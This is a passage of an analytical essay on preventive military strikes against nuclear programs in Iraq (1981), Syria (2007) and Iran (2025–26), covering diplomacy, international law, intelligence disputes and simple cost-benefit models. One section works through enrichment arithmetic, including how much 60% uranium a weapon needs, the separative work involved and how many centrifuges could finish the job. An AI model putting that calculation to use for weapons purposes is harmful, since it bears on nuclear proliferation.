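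Iraq had wanted military and economic sanctions. Diplomats negotiated a milder text to avoid an American veto, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Security Council Seeking Consensus Statement on Israeli Raid*. Tanter (1981), a White House staff member, had recommended on 9 June in *Israel's Air Strike on Iraq's Nuclear Facility* that Washington distance itself from the raid "while avoiding extreme measures designed to punish Israel." Three days later Reagan approved a plan to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Osirak Air Raid*.

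Washington also suspended deliveries of F-16s. Israel could legally use American jets against its neighbours only in legitimate self-defence, so the administration began reviewing the strike. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021) describes how Richard Allen, the national security adviser, then told Reagan he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken the law. Deliveries resumed within a few months.

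The IAEA's Board condemned the raid in June 1981, and in September the agency's General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel. A year later the conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out in response, and the United States did not resume full participation until February 1983.

These consequences were small for a state that believed its survival was at stake. Iraq was already fighting Iran and could hardly open a second war. The Security Council had just found Israel in violation of the UN Charter, which is itself a treaty, but the United States, a permanent member, was unwilling to allow sanctions. Collective punishment of states that seek nuclear weapons also often fails because a permanent member will not allow it.

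Iran was the clearest free rider, since Israel had succeeded where Iran's own raid had failed. If Osirak would have led to a bomb, the American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 also benefited. Saudi Arabia doesn't fit this pattern, because Reiter reports that it agreed to help pay for a new reactor for Iraq. Either the Saudi government did not value the strike, or it could not risk being seen to welcome it.

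The strike also killed a French citizen and cost France a contract. The Security Council called the attack a serious threat to the entire safeguards system, because Israel had bombed a reactor in a country that the IAEA considered to be meeting its obligations. The risk of an oil embargo passed, partly because Iraq had accepted the compromise in the Council. According to a CIA memo quoted by Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, Iraq's acceptance had undercut Arab demands to use oil as a weapon.

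American judgments of the raid became much more favorable after the 1991 war. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, thanked the Israeli pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm", and Bill Clinton said years later that the strike had been "a really good thing". Farley writes in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* that the raid gradually became "respectable".

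But after the war, inspectors also found a large secret weapons program. State Department analysts had expected something similar. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) describes their classified assessment that the raid might have done more harm than good and that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors. The discovery helped the raid's reputation by making Saddam look more dangerous, but it also showed that the raid had not stopped him.

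Begin's decision became a policy, the "Begin Doctrine", under which Israel undertakes to prevent its enemies in the region from acquiring nuclear weapons. The policy makes it easier for other governments to leave strikes to Israel, and for potential targets to prepare. Iraqi officials turned to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, which taught them to disperse and disguise their facilities and to build walls that blow away in an explosion but leave the rest of the structure standing.

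### Did Israel delay an Iraqi bomb?

Iraq still had no nuclear weapon in 1991, and defenders of the raid take this as evidence that it worked. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's 2004 article the best argued of these defences. Tamsett held that without Osirak, Iraq lost its plutonium route and had to enrich uranium, which presented problems that it never solved. Peter Ford's thesis, *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, credits the raid with delaying Iraq's nuclear program by at least five to ten years.

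This is right only if Iraq could have taken plutonium from Osirak without France or the IAEA stopping it. Tamsett also suggests that if Israel had not attacked, Iraq might have spent its enrichment money on secret plutonium reactors instead. Iraq did start designing one in 1985, but Reiter replies that it probably did so only because Osirak was gone, and that the project never got beyond theoretical studies.

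Reiter collected estimates of how fast Osirak could have made plutonium. He puts the minimum for a bomb at 5 kg, which would be enough only for a sophisticated design that Iraq may not have been able to build. Dividing 5 kg by each estimate gives the shortest time Iraq could have taken to accumulate enough plutonium if nobody had noticed.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
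|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq, late 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Tamsett's figure is three times Israel's. The CIA thought Iraq could reach 10 kg a year by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium, but strongly doubted it could do so without the IAEA or the French detecting it.

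Secrecy was the harder problem. To make plutonium for one weapon, workers would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods, each weighing up to 20 kg, in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. They would have been working among French technicians who filed daily reports. They would also have used more fuel than normal research required, and France supplied it.

Critics had reasons to distrust the inspections. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months after the Iranian raid, and a wartime blackout could have made the cameras useless. Reiter answers that Iraq couldn't run the reactor without foreign technicians or keep it going without French fuel, so France could have ended any diversion it discovered.

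That argument relies on France being willing to lose a valuable customer. Reiter points out that France had refused to sell the gas-graphite reactor and declined to rebuild Osirak even when Saudi Arabia offered to pay. The second refusal is weaker evidence, since the raid may have influenced it. However, François Mitterrand, who favoured tighter nuclear export controls, had become president the month before the attack.

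Reiter also argues that the raid made Saddam more determined to get a nuclear weapon. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, imprisoned since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures come partly from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability several colleagues and weapons inspectors dispute. Iraq stayed in the NPT on Jafar's advice, so that the IAEA could confirm the destruction of Osirak while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

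By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected enough enriched uranium for a first bomb in 1993 or 1994. Reiter argues that without the strike, Saddam would have kept a much smaller program around a reactor he couldn't misuse, and would probably have started a secret program later than he did.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, reached a more mixed conclusion using new Iraqi sources, including interviews with Jafar and other scientists. She found that before the raid the program lacked consistent political direction, basic organisation and large facilities outside the inspectors' view. The strike triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq to use a harder and slower technique. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later.

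Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons program before the raid. Reiter accepts that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, so in his account the raid enlarged an existing effort. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Saddam wanted a weapon but had no program to build one. Her conclusion depends on the work remaining directionless if Israel had not struck. That is plausible for the early 1980s, when the war with Iran was draining Iraq's resources, but less certain over a decade. Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons, and he might have found another reason to organise the work properly.

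The larger claims of delay don't fit these dates. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to fifteen years. Subtracting fifteen years from Jafar's forecast would put an Iraqi bomb in 1978 or 1979, before Osirak was finished or France had delivered its fuel. Ford's five to ten years would put it between about 1983 and 1989. Iraq could have had the plutonium by then on the French or Israeli estimates, but only if it had evaded everyone at the site. It would also have needed to solve weapon design problems that its scientists still hadn't solved in 1991.

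The raid destroyed the reactor but left the weapons-grade uranium that France had supplied with it in Iraqi hands, under IAEA supervision. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to turn this fuel into a bomb, but the Gulf War ended the effort before its engineers succeeded.

The evidence suggests that Israel closed a poor route to a bomb and pushed Saddam onto a slower one that nobody was inspecting. In *Osirak Revisited* (2005), Jeffrey Lewis says he would rather have faced the inspected reactor than the uninspected program that followed. The Iraqi program ended only after Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost a war and had to let in inspectors with the power to dismantle it. In the willingness condition, p is the chance of ending the threat, which can be far lower than the chance of hitting the target.

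### The law on striking first

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that a state may not use force until an attack has begun. Others argue that the word "inherent" retains an older customary right to forestall an attack that is about to happen.

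The usual test for that older right comes from a dispute over the Caroline, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force used also had to be proportionate. A pre-emptive strike may pass this test, but a preventive strike fails it because, by definition, it comes before an attack is imminent.

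Israel nevertheless claimed self-defence. Iraqi officials had told the United States in August 1980 that their country had been at war with Israel since 1948, and Israel argued that Iraq was close to a nuclear capability. It also said it could not safely bomb the reactor once it was running. This last argument changes the Caroline test from how soon the enemy would attack, as Webster had asked, to how soon Israel would lose its best chance to prevent an attack.

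Begin's account of the decision does not help his case under Webster's test. He said publicly that his government had decided on the strike many months earlier and then put it off several times. Lewis understood Begin to fear that Iraq would have a nuclear capability within one to three years. Israel had plenty of time to deliberate, and American diplomats were still pressing France and Italy on its behalf a few months before the strike.

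The Security Council called the strike a "clear violation" of the Charter but did not state whether anticipatory self-defence is ever lawful. Its members quoted Article 2(4) without mentioning Article 51. They noted that Iraq belonged to the NPT, that Israel had never joined it, and that the IAEA was satisfied with Iraq's conduct. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, explained her vote on the narrow ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. A government could therefore support the resolution and still believe that some early strikes are legal.

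Governments have since become slower to condemn such strikes. The United States adopted preventive force in its 2002 national security strategy, and the UN Security Council passed no resolution against Israel's 2007 attack on Syria. But approval of a strike's results does not make it legal. Customary law changes when states act believing the law permits their actions and other states accept them. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception to a rule confirms that rule.

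Israel and the United States both appealed to the exception when they attacked Iran in June 2025. Israel called its attack pre-emptive, and the United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence on Israel's behalf. Some defenders of Israel's attack also argued that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since 2024, when they fired missiles at each other, so Israel did not need to show a new imminent threat. This argument is stronger than any Begin had, because Iraq and Israel were not exchanging fire in 1981.

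Iran's record at the IAEA was also worse than Iraq's had been, since the Board had found Iran non-compliant the day before the 2025 strikes began. But breaking a safeguards agreement is not an armed attack, so the UN Charter leaves the response to the Security Council. The Council's failure to condemn the strikes is weak evidence that other states accepted them as lawful, since the United States could veto any condemnation.

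Writing when an attack on Iran was expected but had not yet begun, Colonel Patrick Sullivan of West Point's Modern War Institute cited the American-Iranian talks under way in Oman as a sign that peaceful means were available. He also doubted that anyone can tell when a strike on a nuclear program stops being preventive and becomes pre-emptive, because a state that waits for a nuclear test risks nuclear retaliation, while striking earlier may mean bombing a peaceful program.

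The war that began in February 2026 is harder to justify under either argument from 2025. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites eight months earlier, so to satisfy the Caroline test they would have to show that Iran was nevertheless about to attack. If they relied instead on a continuing armed conflict, they would have to explain why the June 2025 ceasefire had not ended it.

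## Why did Israel strike the Syrian reactor alone in 2007?

On 6 September 2007 Israeli jets destroyed an unfinished reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in Syria's eastern desert. Syria had belonged to the NPT since 1969 but had never declared the building to the IAEA. Syria did not retaliate, and no evidence has emerged that it tried to build another reactor. Of all the strikes on nuclear programs, this one best supports the idea that a single willing state can replace collective punishment, although Israel had first asked the United States to do the bombing.

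### Asking an ally to do it

In March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's nuclear program, and found detailed photographs of Al Kibar, according to JNS's *New Details of 2007 Syria Operation May Provide Insight into Iran Attack*. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, set up a secret committee that included three of his predecessors, Shimon Peres, Ehud Barak and Benjamin Netanyahu. The Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, took the evidence to the White House. Abrams (2013) recalls in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* that he saw it there as a deputy national security adviser. He writes that American intelligence confirmed the evidence, and that the reactor, built to a North Korean design, was only a few months from running.

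Israel had only those few months to strike, just as Begin had only until Osirak started up. Once Syria fueled the core, an attack could send radioactive material into the Euphrates, according to a book review published by the Hudson Institute.

President George W. Bush met his senior advisers on 17 June. The Jewish Chronicle, drawing on Abrams's memoir *Tested by Zion*, reports that only Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the reactor. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates and CIA Director Michael Hayden all opposed it. Olmert came to Washington two days later to argue for an American strike in person. His office had told reporters he was going to discuss the Palestinians, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*.

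Bush writes in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that Olmert asked him to "bomb the compound", according to Ynetnews. Bush considered it but decided that attacking a sovereign country without warning or a stated justification would cause "severe blowback", a phrase that The Christian Science Monitor's *Waterboarding and other 'Decision Points' in Bush's war on terror* quotes from the memoir. In July he telephoned Olmert to say that the United States would take the matter to the United Nations instead. Abrams recalls that Olmert replied that Israel would then destroy the reactor itself, according to The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*.

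The United States probably wasn't free riding on Israel, even though the raid removed the reactor without risking any American aircraft. Bush proposed going to the UN, and the publicity would have told Syria that its secret was out and given it time to bring in air defences or load the fuel. That would have made an Israeli raid harder, so Bush probably meant it when he said he preferred diplomacy. It was Olmert who tried to pass the burden to somebody else, and he took it on when nobody else would.

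### The same evidence, two decisions

The Bush administration made its case public on 24 April 2008, seven months after the raid. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), intelligence officials described a reactor for making plutonium, built with North Korean help. They showed a CIA video with photographs from inside the building, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

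American analysts had high confidence that the building at Al Kibar was a reactor. They had only "low confidence" that it was part of a weapons program, a judgment that Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008) relayed from the Washington Post. The main reason for doubt was that the site had no reprocessing plant to extract plutonium.

In American intelligence, a confidence level describes the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the conclusion. So analysts could think a secret plutonium reactor was most plausibly meant for a bomb and still report low confidence, because they had not found the rest of the program. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the day of the briefing, went further than the analysts and said there was good reason to believe the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

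Under a version of the willingness condition, two governments could read this evidence alike and still choose differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that a raid is certain to destroy the reactor and has a downside of 30 for either government. Preventing a Syrian bomb is worth 100 to Israel and 40 to the United States. Israel should then attack if it puts the chance that the reactor is for weapons above 30%, and the United States only if it puts the chance above 75%. If both put it at 60%, Israel attacks and the United States goes to the UN. This difference in stakes fits what happened better than a disagreement over the photographs would.

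The two governments also faced different risks. In recollections published by Ynetnews, Hayden mentions Syrian missiles with chemical warheads that could reach all of Israel, so Israel had far more to fear from retaliation than the United States did. The United States was in the fifth year of a war in Iraq that it had justified with false intelligence about weapons. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that this history constrained Bush, because his intelligence agencies would not support another major operation that rested mainly on their own reports.

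Participants still dispute how much the Iraq precedent mattered. In September 2011 the journalist Bob Woodward presented Cheney's support for a strike as a failure to learn from Iraq. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, called his account "revisionist and misleading". All three had taken part in the deliberations and were not neutral witnesses. Neither were Woodward's anonymous sources or Bush, whose memoir defends his own decision.

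The analysts' doubt looks weaker today. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026) reports that inspectors visited a site in Syria meant for reprocessing in August 2026. That doesn't prove Syria had decided to build a bomb. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the reactor's design very efficient for making weapons material but added that "intentions cannot be judged". If Grossi still won't name a purpose after his inspectors have dug up the site, a government that insisted on proof of intent before striking would have waited far too long.

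### How silence lowered the cost

Begin had announced the Osirak raid, but Olmert said nothing about Al Kibar, and Israel did not admit the attack until March 2018. The historian David Makovsky told The Jerusalem Post that publicizing the strike could have revived Olmert's political fortunes after his failure in Lebanon the year before.

American intelligence officials told The Washington Times (2008) that they too had kept quiet, holding back their evidence for seven months to avoid goading Syria into a military response. Israel struck alone in the sense that American forces took no part in the raid, but the United States had checked the intelligence beforehand and helped to keep the secret afterwards.

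If Israel had boasted about the strike, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would have had to choose between retaliating and looking weak. Israel's silence let him play down the attack instead. A few weeks later, he told the BBC that the jets had hit an empty military building, according to al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026).

Assad's concealment also helped Israel. When Iraq went to the Security Council in 1981, its reactor was declared and the IAEA considered it in order. If Assad had demanded a condemnation, other governments would have asked what Israel had destroyed and why inspectors couldn't see it. He also told the BBC that the building had no air defences, implying that it was harmless. He could equally have left it undefended to avoid drawing attention to it, and the lack of defences made it easier to bomb.

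The raid provoked "neither international condemnation nor significant retaliation" (Scheinmann 2017, *Ten Years Ago, Israel Stopped Bashar al-Assad's Syria*). Arab governments said little, though some had wanted to use oil as a weapon after the Osirak strike.

Israel escaped lightly, but that doesn't show the risk was small. In September 2007 nobody could be sure how Syria's ruler, who had chemical warheads, would react. The officials who withheld their evidence for seven months evidently thought he might still be provoked.

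Secrecy also hampered the inspectors. The IAEA didn't learn what the Americans knew until April 2008, and by then Syria had cleared away the ruins. According to Zappei and Colborne (2026), in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, Grossi now thinks it "very possible" that Syria also set off its own explosions to hinder an investigation. Bush's plan to go to the UN would have given the inspectors the evidence while the building was still standing. It might also have let Syria finish the reactor while diplomats argued, as they had over North Korea.

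### What the inspectors found, and when

Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and then refused to let them return. Two years later, the IAEA was still asking for more samples and for access to three military sites (Taipei Times, 2010). In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Its Board found Syria non-compliant in June and referred it to the Security Council, which took no action. Russia had argued that a destroyed site threatened nobody, so the success of Israel's strike became a reason not to punish Syria.

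The IAEA's investigation made little progress until 2024, when Assad's government let inspectors take samples at three related locations. Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised the agency unrestricted access. In September 2025, the IAEA reported finding particles of processed uranium in the samples, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025).

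On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site it had never declared. In August inspectors had to break through walls there to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. At Al Kibar, excavation uncovered cooling structures consistent with a reactor, and Grossi said Syria had "almost completed" it. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) adds that Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself.

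The Board closed the case on 9 September 2026, the same day it reported Iran to the Security Council. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia proposed the resolution ending the 2011 finding of non-compliance, and nobody objected. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group cited by Zappei and Colborne, still wants to know the full extent of the reprocessing project and of North Korea's role. Grossi said he had no instructions to look further into North Korea. At the meeting, Iran condemned Israel's attacks on Syria and demanded that Israel answer for them, according to *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna.

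The raid destroyed the reactor but left its fuel out of inspectors' sight for almost nineteen years. Israel considered bombing to deal with the fuel too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes "Site 99", apparently the site Syria declared in July, where Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project. Israeli forces bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. Israeli officials say they later threatened to bomb it again, although an American official denies that they ever came close. When Israel detected movement nearby in the summer of 2026 and suspected that Syria was breaking its commitments, the United States asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA.

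Inspectors counted the material and installed cameras, whereas bombing could only have buried it. This was possible because Syria's new government wanted to cooperate, which Assad never had. When Axios reported the agreement in August 2026, removal of the material from the site had not begun. American officials hoped to finish it by the end of the year, and Israel had said that it would not tolerate nuclear material remaining at the site. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) quotes Syria's foreign minister as saying that the material will stay in Syria's custody.

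### Could another strike go as well?

Al Kibar was an unusually convenient target. Syria also had a fuel plant, a store and plans for reprocessing, but none of these could yield plutonium without the reactor, and Syria had only one reactor of this kind. Bombing one building therefore stopped the rest of the program. The core also held no fuel yet, so Israel could bomb it without spreading fission products along a river, which would not have been possible a few months later.

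Foreign help made the reactor hard to replace. After losing Osirak, Iraq put thousands of its own scientists to work, but Syria had relied on North Korea for the design and much of the work, and the raid exposed that relationship. But the fuel rods show that Syria had mastered part of the process on its own, and it could have used them in a second reactor if it had managed to build one.

Syria had only about three and a half years to try building another reactor before its civil war began in 2011 and made such a project nearly impossible. It is fair to credit the raid with stopping the reactor, but less fair to credit it with keeping Syria without one for all of Assad's remaining seventeen years in power.

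Syria's weakness mattered less than Assad's choices. He could have fired missiles at Israeli cities, but he would have risked a war he was likely to lose, over a building he was pretending not to care about. A stronger state might have accepted that risk, and so might one that had already boasted of its program and could not dismiss its loss as unimportant.

Defenders of the raid gained a new argument when the Islamic State, a jihadist group, overran much of eastern Syria in 2014. Tikvah's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel's 2007 Bombing* notes that the area around Al Kibar became the group's heartland. If the reactor had started up in 2008, its fuel could have held several years' worth of plutonium by the time the group arrived. The Islamic State could have scattered the fuel with ordinary explosives, or threatened to, though it had no means of turning the fuel into a nuclear weapon.

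The danger was real, but it depended on several things going wrong. Bush's diplomacy would have had to fail, Assad would have had to lose the site without removing the fuel, and the war would have had to unfold much as it did even with a working reactor in the war zone. Israel couldn't have foreseen any of this, so averting the danger would have been more a matter of luck than judgment. The raid also left 73 tonnes of natural uranium hidden in Syria during the war. Natural uranium is much less dangerous than spent fuel, and there is no sign that any armed group found it. Syrian officials told the Americans that they hadn't known it was there.

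## What did the June 2025 strikes do to Iran's nuclear program?

In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran and wrecked its three major enrichment plants. At the time, Iran also had about 20,000 centrifuges and a stock of near-weapons-grade uranium that a few trucks could carry, whereas Syria had only had one unfinished reactor with no fuel in it. In November 2026, the IAEA still could not verify where Iran's uranium was.

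### Twelve days in June

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven members abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 of the 35 in favour. The Board did not accuse Iran of building a bomb. It wrote that the case raised questions "within the competence" of the Security Council, as SpaceWar reported, but did not refer the case to the Council.

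Iran responded that it would open a new enrichment site and upgrade the centrifuges at Fordow, its plant inside a mountain near Qom. It also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA that day, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American and Iranian negotiators expected to meet in Oman on 15 June for a sixth round of talks. The news site Alfapress reported that Iran had rejected an American offer and was preparing a counterproposal.

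Israel attacked on 13 June, which prevented a planned inspection of the Isfahan plant and planned talks in Oman. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire took hold on 24 June. The IAEA had stopped its inspections when the bombing began. It withdrew all its inspectors for their safety at the end of the month, according to its report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

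Israel therefore struck before anyone had asked the Security Council to act on the new finding. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), after a referral in 2006 the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, then imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions when Iran refused. Russia and China let those resolutions pass, but by June 2025 both were voting against even a finding of non-compliance, so Israel had some reason to expect a veto.

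### Why Israel needed American bombs

Israel could destroy most of what stood above ground. Its aircraft wrecked a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and the electricity supply to the underground halls there. They also hit centrifuge workshops and the buildings at Isfahan where Iran converted uranium from one chemical form to another. Other Israeli strikes killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

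Fordow lies under roughly 80 to 90 metres of rock, too deep for any bomb that Israeli aircraft carry. The United States has the GBU-57, a 13.6-tonne bomb built to burrow through rock and concrete before it explodes, and only its B-2 bomber carries it operationally. Seven B-2s dropped twelve of these bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz. Without them, Israel could have tried to seal Fordow's entrances or send in commandos.

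At Isfahan the United States fired cruise missiles from a submarine instead. According to press accounts of a closed briefing, General Dan Caine, the top American officer, told senators that the tunnels there were probably too deep even for the GBU-57. The IAEA believes that Iran kept much of its most highly enriched uranium in those tunnels.

Israel started this war alone, but the United States joined the strike, and each government affected the other's willingness condition. Nine days of Israeli attacks had crippled the air defences that American bombers would otherwise have faced, which made it less risky for the United States to join. The American bombs then raised the whole campaign's chance of success.

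A state may also attack because it expects a stronger ally to finish the job. In the earlier example with six states, destroying the program was worth 100 to the likely striker and attacking cost it 40. Suppose the striker has a 30% chance of success alone and a 60% chance if its ally joins, and let r be the probability that the ally joins. Its expected gain is

100 × [0.3 × (1 − r) + 0.6 × r] − 40 = 30r − 10

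This is positive when r exceeds one third. A government that would never attack alone will therefore attack if it thinks the chance of drawing in its ally is better than one in three. The ally's choice also changes once the attack begins. Staying out can no longer give it peace, and would leave an angry enemy with its best-protected plant.

It is uncertain whether Israel's leaders reasoned this way, but the incentive existed. When the United States refused to bomb Al Kibar in 2007, Olmert could still order Israel to destroy it, but an American refusal in 2025 would have left Fordow's centrifuges largely out of Israel's reach. A treaty that relies on a willing state to attack a site like Fordow would need the United States to be willing, because only it has the necessary bomb.

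### Months or years?

Estimates of the damage began to conflict within days. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, produced the most pessimistic early estimate of how long the strikes had delayed the program, and it leaked to the press. The CIA, the Pentagon's spokesman and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission then estimated much longer delays. Outside government, the Institute for Science and International Security published an assessment, and Rafael Grossi of the IAEA gave his in a television interview.

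| Who | Date in 2025 | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA | 24 June (leak) | Early intelligence, about a day after the American strikes; low confidence | A delay of a few months |
| Institute for Science and International Security | 24 June | Mainly commercial satellite images | Enrichment program effectively destroyed, but uranium and some centrifuges might survive |
| CIA | 25 June | A source or method it called historically reliable but did not identify | Key facilities destroyed; years to rebuild them |
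| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Unpublished | Ability to develop weapons set back by many years |
| Grossi, IAEA | 29 June | Satellite images and earlier inspections, no access | Some centrifuges could be enriching uranium again within months |
| Pentagon | 2 July | Unpublished intelligence assessments | A delay of one to two years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Grossi was talking about how soon Iran could get a few groups of centrifuges running, and the CIA about how long it would take to rebuild whole facilities. Iran could plausibly have some centrifuges running in months and still need years to rebuild the facilities. Neither estimate is of the time Iran would need to make a bomb, which depends mostly on what happened to its uranium.

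The American and Israeli governments were also judging the success of their own strikes. President Trump immediately said that the strikes had "obliterated" the program, and the DIA leak embarrassed him. His administration used the weaker phrase "significantly degraded" in its national security strategy, published late in 2025. The DIA had less reason to exaggerate the operation's success, but it had also had the least time to study the results. Outside analysts could see craters and collapsed roofs but not the inside of a hall under 80 metres of rock.

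The damage to the enrichment plants is the least disputed effect of the strikes. Murphy describes all three as destroyed or badly damaged. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* argued in June 2026 that few or none of the roughly 20,000 centrifuges at the main sites still worked, and that Iran might have abandoned the sites.

That leaves out any centrifuges Iran had built but not installed there. The IAEA had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production years before the war, after Iran restricted the agency's monitoring and removed its cameras. Nobody outside Iran knows how many machines or parts were in storage elsewhere. Diplomats believe the Isfahan plant that Iran declared the day before the attack is inside the tunnel complex, but the IAEA told its members in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held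 any nuclear material.

Strikes can destroy machinery more easily than knowledge. Israel killed some of the program's leading scientists, whose experience may be hard to replace, particularly in weapon design. But Iran has built and run centrifuges for decades, and the Isfahan nuclear centre alone employs thousands of people, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iraq began its enrichment effort in the 1980s with far less experience and had a working centrifuge by 1990.

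### The uranium that outlasted the centrifuges

The IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 408.6 kg in mid-May 2025. Its figure for 13 June, 440.9 kg, is partly an estimate. CFJC Today's *Iran increased stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium before Israeli attack* reports that the agency based it on information from Iran, its own checks between 17 May and 12 June, and the plants' past output. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium, most of it enriched to much lower levels, was 9,874.9 kg.

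By reaching 60%, Iran had already done nearly all the work of enrichment. Engineers measure that work in separative work units. For a plant that takes in F kilograms of uranium and turns out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Here p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the feed. If 25 kg of uranium at 90% is enough for one weapon, and the waste from the last step still contains 20% uranium-235, Iran would need to feed in about 44 kg of its 60% material for each weapon. Its 440.9 kg would then be enough for ten weapons, the same number the IAEA's yardstick gives.

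Making those 44 kg of 60% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,500 units of enrichment work if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Raising them from 60% to 90% takes only about 56 more, or 1% of the total. A group of 174 advanced centrifuges, fewer than 1% of the centrifuges Iran had before the strikes, could do this in a little over three weeks at about five units a year each.

Destroying the plants therefore did much more to stop Iran from making new 60% uranium than to stop it from using what it already had. Iran would still have to recover that material and find somewhere to enrich it further. It would then have to turn the gas into metal and build a working device. Israel's attack on the conversion buildings at Isfahan may have slowed this later work more than the loss of most of the centrifuges did.

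According to Mediafax, Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. In June he spoke of a "widespread impression" that it had not moved since before the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency believes one site holds 200 kg or more, which would be enough for four or five weapons. The Jerusalem Post describes the whole stock as buried under rubble and expects recovery to take weeks or months, with special machines and protective suits.

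These beliefs are based on satellite images and the uranium's earlier location. Satellites can show a truck at a tunnel entrance but not its load. The day before the 2026 war began, the IAEA reported "regular vehicular activity" around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Workers could have been clearing debris, strengthening the entrance or removing uranium.

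By November 2026 the IAEA could not verify the condition or location of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. The whereabouts of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium were also unknown, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. Tabnak pointed out that this does not prove Iran has diverted any of it to a weapon.

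### Why nobody can measure the delay

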